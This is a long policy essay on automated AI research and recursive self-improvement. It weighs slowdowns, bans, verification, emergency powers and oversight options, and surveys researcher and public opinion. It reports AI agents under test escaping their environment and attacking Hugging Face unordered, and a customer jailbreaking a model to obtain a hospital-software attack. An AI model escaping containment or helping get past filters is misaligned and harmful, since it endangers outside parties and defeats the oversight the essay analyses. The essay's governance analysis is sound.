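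Eth and Davidson estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The efficiency of training language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, and the cost-efficiency of running them doubled about every 3.6 months after late 2021. They settle on a doubling time of roughly six months for both training and running. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which puts *r* above 1.

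The data is inconclusive. The eight-month figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. If total research effort doubled every eight months, *r* could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.6 based on that interval alone. Image recognition improved only about half as fast as language models, and close to half of the algorithm families in a broader study barely improved at all. However, these figures measure only efficiency and leave out new abilities, which Eth and Davidson think may have contributed even more.

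The simple model also leaves out several things, above all the computing power researchers need to test their ideas. If a company doubled its number of AI researchers without adding chips, each would have less than half as much computing power for experiments, because the extra researchers would need chips to run on too. Training also takes time, so a doubling can't happen in 1.4 months if it depends on a new model that takes three months to train.

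Eth and Davidson think these obstacles would slow the acceleration but might not prevent it, because better algorithms also make experiments and training runs cheaper and faster. But with *r* at 1.2, the simple model implies infinitely many doublings within about 37 months, so *r* would have to fall at some point.

AI companies keep buying chips. Ball points out in Hyperdimensional that METR ruled out extra training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but that agents write code and design experiments using the computing power that runs models. Every frontier developer has expanded this capacity enormously. If he's right about its importance, the acceleration depends partly on how much money companies can raise.

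Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed limiting chips instead, through a moratorium on new data centres (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). This would worsen the shortage of computing for experiments, but companies could still improve their software on the chips they have.

Cunningham and other researchers have found that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. AI can help a lot without reaching that point, as a small change to the model shows. If people still do part of the research, doubling AI's capability might raise monthly research by a factor of only 1.4. Even with *r* at 1.2, each doubling would then take 1.27 times as long as the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if the factor were above 1.78.

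The twofold acceleration that METR estimated could be a one-time gain, with a company doubling its pace and then staying there. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, counts this as one possible outcome of self-improvement, along with an explosion and gains that quickly fizzle out. Mowshowitz is more worried. He takes METR's report to mean that there is no obvious obstacle to full recursive self-improvement, and says a naive extrapolation puts it less than a year away. But METR had no confidence in its own conclusion about bottlenecks.

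### Why more data may not settle it

In July 2025 CSET brought together researchers, forecasters and policy experts, some from frontier developers, to discuss automated AI R&D. They often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how it would unfold. CSET describes four:

- In an explosion, AI first makes research perhaps 20 per cent more productive, then ten times, then 100 times, as each improvement helps to remove the next obstacle.
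- In a fizzle, AI also automates more and more of the research, but the discoveries become too small to sustain the acceleration.
- Under Amdahl's law, progress stays limited by the tasks that AI can't do, such as inventing new research programmes or operating data centres.
- In the "expanding pie", research moves fast but keeps requiring new kinds of work that only people can do.

People who disagree about how fast AI will progress could each take the same result as support for their view. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone who expected slow progress could blame the models' limited intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer. Similarly, when AI takes over more tasks, one person sees momentum and another sees the easy tasks running out.

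The participants also disagreed about how soon the effects would be felt outside the companies. An AI system that was excellent at AI research might still need a lot of data to learn biology, or months of trial and error in a laboratory. In that case, a government would have some time between the automation of research inside a company and the largest effects on everyone else, though it would have almost none if the skills transferred easily to other fields.

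Policymakers can't wait for experts to agree, because the experts may not agree until the outcome is obvious. Despite their differences, most participants thought an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments should prepare. That supports building the tools for a slowdown, as the letter's signatories want, but it is a much weaker argument for using them immediately.

### Whether oversight can keep up

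In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez worries that each cycle of self-improvement leaves less time to check a model before it helps build the next one. In the simple model, if *r* were 1.2 and the first doubling took four months, the fifth would take about 11 weeks, as long as METR spent on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The fifth doubling would begin less than 14 months after the first began, and from then on every assessment done at METR's speed would describe an obsolete system.

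Assessors could also use AI to work faster, but they would have to trust it, and people at Anthropic already read only a tiny fraction of what agents do there. So there is good evidence that oversight can't keep up at some companies, even if an intelligence explosion never happens. This justifies slowing research to the speed at which people can check it, but not necessarily stopping it.

### What a broad ban would also stop

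Ball objects mainly to a ban on using AI to build better AI. He argues that this would outlaw weak recursion, a long-standing practice in the field. He compares the current debate to the climate movement, part of which, he says, moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing growth and energy use in general.

He also thinks the dangerous abilities have valuable uses. Better chemical design could lead to new materials as well as poisons, and biomedical breakthroughs will need models that are very good at synthetic biology. An AI system that finds a software flaw has only discovered an existing weakness, which a hostile government may already know about.

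Ball's most persuasive example is safety research. Frontier developers rely on AI to monitor agents, strengthen their cyber-security and study how models work. Without these tools, he says, making AI safe would become much harder and perhaps impossible.

Exempting safety research from a ban would be difficult because it is hard to separate from other AI research. For example, researchers concerned with safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Eth and Davidson list the method among the biggest software advances in language models, because it turned programs that imitated internet text into useful assistants. Exempting it as safety research would have sped up the whole industry.

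This is a strong objection to a ban on all use of AI in AI research, but a much weaker one to a speed limit, which would let companies use AI for whatever they liked as long as their best models didn't improve too quickly. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait suggests that a company can draw a rough line between capabilities research and safety work. A ban on AI building AI would also still let doctors use existing models.

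A slowdown would delay better medical treatments. Suppose that a one-year delay held back a treatment that would have saved 100,000 lives in that year. Counting only the roughly eight billion people alive today, the delay would still be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 80,000. Nobody can measure a reduction that small, so the claim that a delay would achieve it is easy to make and impossible to refute. The calculation is mostly useful for explaining why supporters and opponents of a slowdown frustrate each other. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10 per cent will give little weight to the delayed treatment, while someone who thinks the risk is zero will count only the lives lost.

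### Economic growth and the race with China

Opponents of a slowdown also worry about jobs, investment and American power. In the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro warns that an alliance of left-wing and right-wing populists could bring in development pauses, data-centre moratoriums and sweeping regulation. He thinks together these would hold back American companies and limit AI's economic benefits. He would rather the federal government spend more on safety research and help hospitals, schools and manufacturers adopt AI faster.

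Much of what Castro wants is compatible with a speed limit, because a hospital can take years to make good use of an existing model. A limit would cost developers more, because their investors have paid for rapid progress.

Donald Trump opposes regulating AI on strategic grounds. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would stifle it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He accepted that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

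The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the best American models would be less capable and Chinese companies would have less to learn from them. That is plausible, since some Chinese developers use distillation, but whether the United States would stay ahead depends on the size of the effect. If Chinese developers started four months behind and American companies worked at half speed for a year, the American companies would make six months' worth of progress. To stay behind them, Chinese developers would have to make less than ten months' worth, which means slowing by more than a sixth. If they slowed by a third, the American lead would shrink to two months.

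A short slowdown by one country is therefore tolerable, but a long one is risky without Chinese participation. The same is true between companies. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off.

The companies' leaders describe a problem that is easier to solve than a true prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would keep racing even after the others stopped. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too, and Amodei has made a similar statement, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. If they mean what they say, each mainly needs proof that the others have stopped. Such statements are easy to make, but good verification would also show whether they were sincere.

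### What an international agreement would need

Scientific American notes that a slowdown would require rival companies and several governments to accept the same limits at the same time, though no treaty obliges them to. An agreement would need a limit that everyone can measure, a way to verify compliance, and a response when someone breaks the limit.

Training compute is the easiest thing to measure, but a fixed limit on it would weaken quickly. If software efficiency doubles every six months, developers can get four times as much out of the same compute after a year, so governments would have to cut the limit by three-quarters every year to hold capability steady. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would fall to about 6 × 10²⁴ after two years and would then cover many more companies. Eth and Davidson warn that in a software explosion, governments would need to follow companies' research and test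 their internal models.

A limit on capability itself avoids this problem, but the countries would have to agree on the tests and let someone run them on unreleased models. Compliance with a ban on fully autonomous research would be even harder to measure, because inspectors would need to know whether people or AI systems had really made the decisions.

Anthropic accepts that a credible pause would need verification. EM360Tech explains that this is harder than counting missiles because training runs are more difficult to detect than silos, and companies use the same chips and data centres for ordinary work. Inspectors can find a huge data centre fairly easily, but they also need to know what it is being used for.

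Random inspections could help detect large projects. If inspectors examined a site's computing records for a randomly chosen tenth of all weeks, they would have a 72 per cent chance of examining at least one week of a 12-week training run. For a two-week experiment, the chance would be only 19 per cent. Both figures hold only if the inspectors know about the site and nobody has falsified the records. An agreement would be much better at catching a secret attempt to train a giant model than at catching the small experiments that lead to a better algorithm.

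The countries should also decide in advance how to respond to a breach, because a secret project could move fast. Suppose one country kept to half its normal pace while another secretly worked at twice the normal pace. After three months, the second would have gained four and a half months of normal progress on the first. The response could begin with urgent inspections and continue with cuts to chip exports. As a last resort, the other countries could stop observing the limit. If that were their only option, they might ignore small breaches to preserve the agreement.

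### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have started talking about AI but have not agreed to limit research. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to their statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about the kind of system Sanders wants to ban.

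US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Shared tests would help a future agreement, since nobody can enforce a limit on capability without a common way to measure it.

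Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese state news agency, Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. This agreement between states reserves decisions about the use of weapons for people, but a company in either country could still let AI systems design their own successors.

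Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December and have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could build on the dialogue with a narrow agreement not to let AI systems develop their successors without human direction. Neither country is known to allow this now, so neither would have to give up its current research. Verification would be poor at first, but each government could start by requiring it of its own companies.

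### Threatening a rival's project

Without an agreement, a government could try to deter a rival by threatening to sabotage its most dangerous projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival making a bid for AI dominance could respond with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks on data centres. They call this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

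The main attraction of deterrence is that it doesn't require the two sides to trust each other. But each side has to notice the other's project in time and know which projects would provoke an attack. A new data centre the size of a town is hard to hide, but Eth and Davidson describe a sudden improvement in software on existing chips, which is much easier to conceal. Chan and colleagues want states to signal more clearly what they would try to deter, which would reduce the risk of an attack based on a misunderstanding.

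The risk is greater because AI agents have already attacked outside companies without anyone ordering them to. If escaped American agents broke into a Chinese data centre, China might mistake it for the sabotage the United States had threatened. The new incident channel would help only if the American company knew its agents had escaped.

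## How the options compare on the same three cases

The measures proposed for research-capable AI systems are triggered at different times. Annual audits happen whether or not anything has gone wrong, while an official with emergency powers can act only when there is a danger. The table compares the main options as they stood in early December 2026. Its speeds assume that measures not yet law have passed.

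| Option | What sets it off | Internal use? | Who decides | Speed | Main cost | Most likely failure | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A date, a release or an incident | Partly | The developer writes; regulators read | 72 hours to 15 days for state incident reports; about three months for summaries | Staff time; some trade secrets | Nobody asks for the important figure | In force in California and the EU; New York and Illinois start in January 2027 |
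| Company thresholds | The developer finds that it has reached a set level | Yes | The developer | Same day, after a finding that may take months | Lost time against rivals | The developer reaches the finding late | Voluntary levels; California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework |
| Outside assessment | A yearly audit, or continuing access | Yes, with enough access | The assessor judges; others act | Days if embedded; up to a year for an audit | Skilled staff; possible leaks | The developer ignores the advice | Voluntary pledges; Illinois audits start in 2028 |
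| Reserved decisions | Work reaches a listed step | Yes | A named person at the developer | Immediate | Slower research | The person approves work they don't understand | Company policy |
| Emergency orders | An official finds a grave danger or a listed incident | Yes under the FRONTIER Act; unclear under the AI Kill Switch Act | A cabinet secretary | Same day, once officials know | Lost work; harm to users; possible abuse | Nobody detects the danger in time | Two pending bills; the EU can restrict sales |
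| Access limits | A customer's request or application | No | Usually the developer | Seconds | Blocked legitimate work | Jailbreaks, stolen accounts and open-weight models | Mostly voluntary |
| Pacing or bans | A limit on capability, computing or autonomy | Yes, if inspectors can see it | Governments, or companies by agreement | Slow to agree; then applies before training | Delayed benefits; perhaps a lost lead | A poor measure, or a rival that stays out | Pending bill; no agreement between countries |

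### An unreleased agent halves the cost of training

In this case, a company's internal agent finds a much cheaper way to train models. Nobody is hurt, the company releases nothing, and it has no customers to inform.

An embedded evaluator who could read the research logs would probably notice the discovery within days. She could ask whether anyone at the company understood the new code and what the company planned to do with the savings. Disclosure would be slower. Current state laws might not require the company to report the discovery at all, and a mandatory quarterly report on compute efficiency would reveal it only at the next deadline. A compliance auditor might miss it because the company has not broken any rule.

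The discovery probably wouldn't take the company past a threshold based on the speed of progress. If effective computing normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year to meet Anthropic's definition of doubled progress. Even three such discoveries in one year would bring only 72-fold growth.

Reserved decisions could slow the use of the new algorithm but wouldn't prevent its discovery. Someone would have to approve the first large training run that used it. But if the company defined "large" by computing power alone, a run that used to need 1.5 times the limit would now need 0.75 times the limit and could start without approval.

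The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the same weakness, because its pause would cover only systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*.

The bill's definition of superintelligence could instead be too broad. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include the ability to accelerate AI R&D. If a court treated that ability as sufficient by itself, the bill would ban the agent in this case, along with tools that every frontier developer already uses. A speed limit on models would have no effect until the company trained a better model.

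Emergency orders and access limits would do nothing here. That is the right result for emergency orders, since a more efficient algorithm is not an imminent catastrophe. This case mainly requires someone outside the company to know about the discovery and be able to ask what comes next.

### Agents under test attack an outside company

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible. None of the seven options would guarantee earlier detection, and reporting duties help only once a company knows there is an incident to report.

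House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. If OpenAI had met this deadline in July, Congress would have heard about the attack by July 22, nine days after it ended. A one-hour deadline would have shortened that delay by less than two days.

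Outside assessors could do the most good before a test begins. Checking whether a test environment is cut off from the internet is ordinary security work, and an assessor can do it without predicting how the agents will behave. But the assessor's contract has to cover the company's tests as well as its finished models. A reserved decision would give a senior employee one chance to ask whether the environment is cut off before approving the test.

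Company thresholds are awkward here because the developer often runs the test to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. If strong isolation is required only after a model has shown dangerous hacking skills, the test that reveals those skills may be run without that isolation. A company could avoid this by treating every new model as above the threshold until testing shows otherwise.

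An emergency order could stop any agents still active and make the company preserve its records, once officials knew which company to order. Access limits would do nothing because the agents are not customers. A speed limit or a ban on superintelligence probably wouldn't apply to a test of an existing model, although a slower schedule might give staff more time to secure it.

Two other proposals, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue, according to Crowell & Moring. Under the CLAIM Act, a developer would be liable if its system caused harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person. The victim would therefore avoid the main difficulty with existing hacking law, which is finding an employee who intended the attack. A lawsuit comes too late to stop an attack, but the risk of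 being sued would give developers a financial reason to isolate their tests properly.

### A customer obtains a working method for serious harm

In this case, a paying customer gets around the filters on a released model and obtains a working attack on hospital software. Access limits are the only option that operates during the conversation. If they fail, the developer can still use its records to identify the customer, close the account and warn the software's maker, but it can't take back the attack method.

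Most of the other options have to work before release. Government testers might find the skill, particularly if they have classified knowledge of similar attacks. A company threshold could make strong filters a condition of release, and a named person could refuse to approve a release without them. All of this depends on testers getting the model to do what the customer later gets it to do, and thousands of customers will try more approaches than a small team can.

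An emergency order shutting down the service because of one customer would cut off all the others, and that customer would still have the method. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow a narrower order to suspend a single account, though the developer could do that itself. A wider order would make sense if anyone could repeat what the customer did and the developer couldn't quickly block it.

Disclosure might also come too late. The state laws define incidents mostly by harm or loss of control, so a method that nobody has used yet may not count as one. A speed limit would not affect the customer that day, though it might have delayed the skill and given defenders more time to repair software. A ban on fully autonomous self-improvement might make no difference, because people can build a dangerous model too.

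### What each option needs from the others

An emergency order depends on several earlier steps. Suppose developers notice half of their agents' break-outs and report 80 per cent of the ones they notice, and officials act in time in half of the reported cases. Orders would then stop only 20 per cent of break-outs. Either improvement alone would raise this to 40 per cent: officials always acting in time, or developers noticing every break-out. But better detection is worth more, because a developer that knows about a break-out can also stop it without waiting for an order.

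A compliance audit is only as good as the standard it checks against, and the developer usually writes that standard. An adequacy assessment needs some agreement on what counts as adequate. Otherwise, developers will prefer the assessor who expects the least.

A speed limit needs a measure of progress that both the government and the companies trust. METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain for this purpose, and the testers would also need access to every company's unreleased models.

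Someone other than the developer needs to confirm whether a model has reached a company threshold. An embedded evaluator could do this, but she needs an official or board committee with the power to act on her findings. Access limits also depend on thresholds and tests, since a developer will not restrict a skill it doesn't know its model has.

Governments can put these measures in place out of order. An emergency power passed tomorrow would be useful against an obvious danger, such as agents openly attacking a power grid, but it would be nearly useless against hidden dangers until detection and reporting improved. Funding measurement and record-keeping early is therefore a good investment, even for someone who mainly wants a speed limit or a shutdown power.

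### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of the arguments over these options are about facts, such as whether AI research will keep accelerating, how often agents try to escape their controls, and how much a model helps a criminal. Better evidence could settle these arguments, but today's evidence is consistent with very different answers.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Two people might agree on how much safety a one-year slowdown would bring and which medicines it would delay, and still disagree about whether the added safety is worth the delay. They may also disagree about whom to trust with power, since some people worry more about governments abusing emergency orders and others about companies setting their own thresholds.

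People often confuse the two kinds of disagreement. An opponent of a slowdown may think that progress will soon level off, or that faster progress is worth the danger. Another study like METR's could change the mind of someone who expects progress to level off, but it would do little to persuade someone who already expects rapid progress and welcomes it.

Several options are reasonable under both fast and slow forecasts:

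- **Reporting and embedded evaluators** are cheap if progress turns out to be slow. Teams of ten assessors at six developers might cost about $60 million a year. If progress is fast, they may provide the only early warning.
- **A short list of reserved decisions** costs little when large training runs are rare. It becomes more expensive as research speeds up, which is also when it is most useful.
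- **Limits on hacking skills** respond to abilities that models already have, so the case for them doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.
- **An emergency power that expires quickly and gets early court review** could sit unused for years. A slow forecast mostly adds to the time in which someone might abuse it, which makes the expiry date and the court more important.

An immediate speed limit is much harder to justify if AI is expected to advance slowly, unless oversight is already failing at today's pace. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence depends more on how dangerous such a system would be than on when it arrives.

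Congress could also write a speed limit into law and leave it switched off until an independent body found that research had accelerated dangerously. The limit would do little harm if progress stayed slow. But it would need a good measure of acceleration and an institution people trusted to switch it on, so it would postpone both kinds of disagreement without resolving them.

### What AI researchers think

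Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on researchers' views in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

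Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI R&D one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse by speeding up capabilities in general. In 17 interviews, people worried that society would not adapt in time. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, although 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. People at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

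Field and colleagues also asked the researchers whether developers would keep research-capable models to themselves, and they report two different figures. According to their abstract, 17 of the 25 expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Their chart covers only the 20 who took a clear position on release, and half of those expected developers to keep the models internal. Those who expected internal use pointed to the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power. Those who expected public release mostly thought that companies would need the revenue.

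Opinion was split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a major response from developers or governments. They are hard to specify, because a limit that is easy to check, such as a benchmark score, may have little to do with the danger, and one that describes the danger, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure. Some researchers thought that enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. One said that late limits are "useless when you actually need them", but that early ones could handicap useful work.

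Almost all of the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting on automated AI R&D and more visibility into internal use. But only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed limits, and the others may support both.

The sample is small and probably over-represents people who take self-improvement seriously. Field and colleagues found seven participants through papers on subjects such as intelligence explosions, eight through relevant conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts. One author did the main analysis alone, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured and the attack on Hugging Face, either of which may have changed some participants' views.

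### What the public thinks

Most Americans want AI development to slow down, but far fewer want it to stop. In an AP-NORC poll in late September 2026, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76 per cent) and Republicans (54 per cent) said "too quickly".

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Fourteen per cent favoured the current pace and 5 per cent a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة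 على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that very few people in a survey from the same month wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30 per cent, because a pause until the safety tests are done is much milder than a permanent stop. Neither result shows majority support for a ban on superintelligence.

Attitudes to China also depend on the wording. In Quinnipiac's poll, 69 per cent said it was important to keep competing with China, but 81 per cent put safety ahead of staying in front on innovation. AP-NORC's stricter measure counted only people who called a goal "extremely" or "very" important. Slightly fewer than half gave competing with China that rating, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). How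 much progress to give up is a question of values, and the public leans clearly towards caution.

It is less clear whom people would trust to enforce that caution. Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent had little or no trust in AI company leaders, and in the AP-NORC poll 39 per cent trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. Proposals that divide power among assessors, officials and courts fit these figures better than proposals that rely on only one of them.

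People are also more worried about the dangerous customer than about the escaped agents. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more concerned about autonomous agents harming it. In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These questions were about AI in general, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would want done with an unreleased agent that finds a better training algorithm.

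### What could pass the next Congress

Strong public support will not be enough to pass a strong law. Donald Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators, seven more than to overcome a filibuster, and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

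The libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) argues that the need for Trump's signature could produce light rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants a slowdown, fears that a bill weak enough to win a veto-proof majority wouldn't be especially useful. Both could be right about different measures. A good incident-reporting law costs developers little and might survive this process, but a speed limit probably wouldn't.

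Chip controls have the best short-term prospects because Congress can attach them to the annual defence bill. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump would have to sign it because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, guesses that the chance of at least a couple of the chip measures passing is up to 65 per cent. Even if the measures passed, they would do nothing about the cheaper algorithm or the escaped agents at an American company. They might help a little with the dangerous customer, by delaying Chinese open-weight models with similar skills.

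The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act have sponsors from both parties, which gives them a better chance in the Senate than most AI bills. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring, the incidents would include "unsafe recursive self-improvement". Audits before release would come too late for the unreleased agent, so the reporting rule matters more in that case. Its effect would depend largely on how Congress defined "unsafe".

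Bans are the least likely option to be adopted. Bernie Sanders plans to reintroduce his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Representative Ro Khanna is reportedly preparing a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, which would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable has begun a campaign costing at least $1 million to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*.

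Committee chairs in Congress can hold hearings, demand documents and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) explains. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials. Wiblin suggests asking developers under oath which models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have withheld embarrassing safety results. A committee could also ask about a halved training cost. But hearings happen only occasionally, and a committee has to know what to ask.

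More money for the government's AI testing centre would have to go through a spending or defence bill, but presidents find those hard to veto. The money would pay for some of the measurement that audits, thresholds and speed limits need.

Wiblin expects that only another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face would change Trump's mind or produce a veto-proof majority. He recommends drafting laws now, because after such an incident the politicians involved would know less about AI and the public might be furious. A law written in a hurry would probably address only the incident that prompted it. For instance, if a customer had used a public model to attack hospitals, Congress might impose strict access limits but not regulate developers' internal agents.
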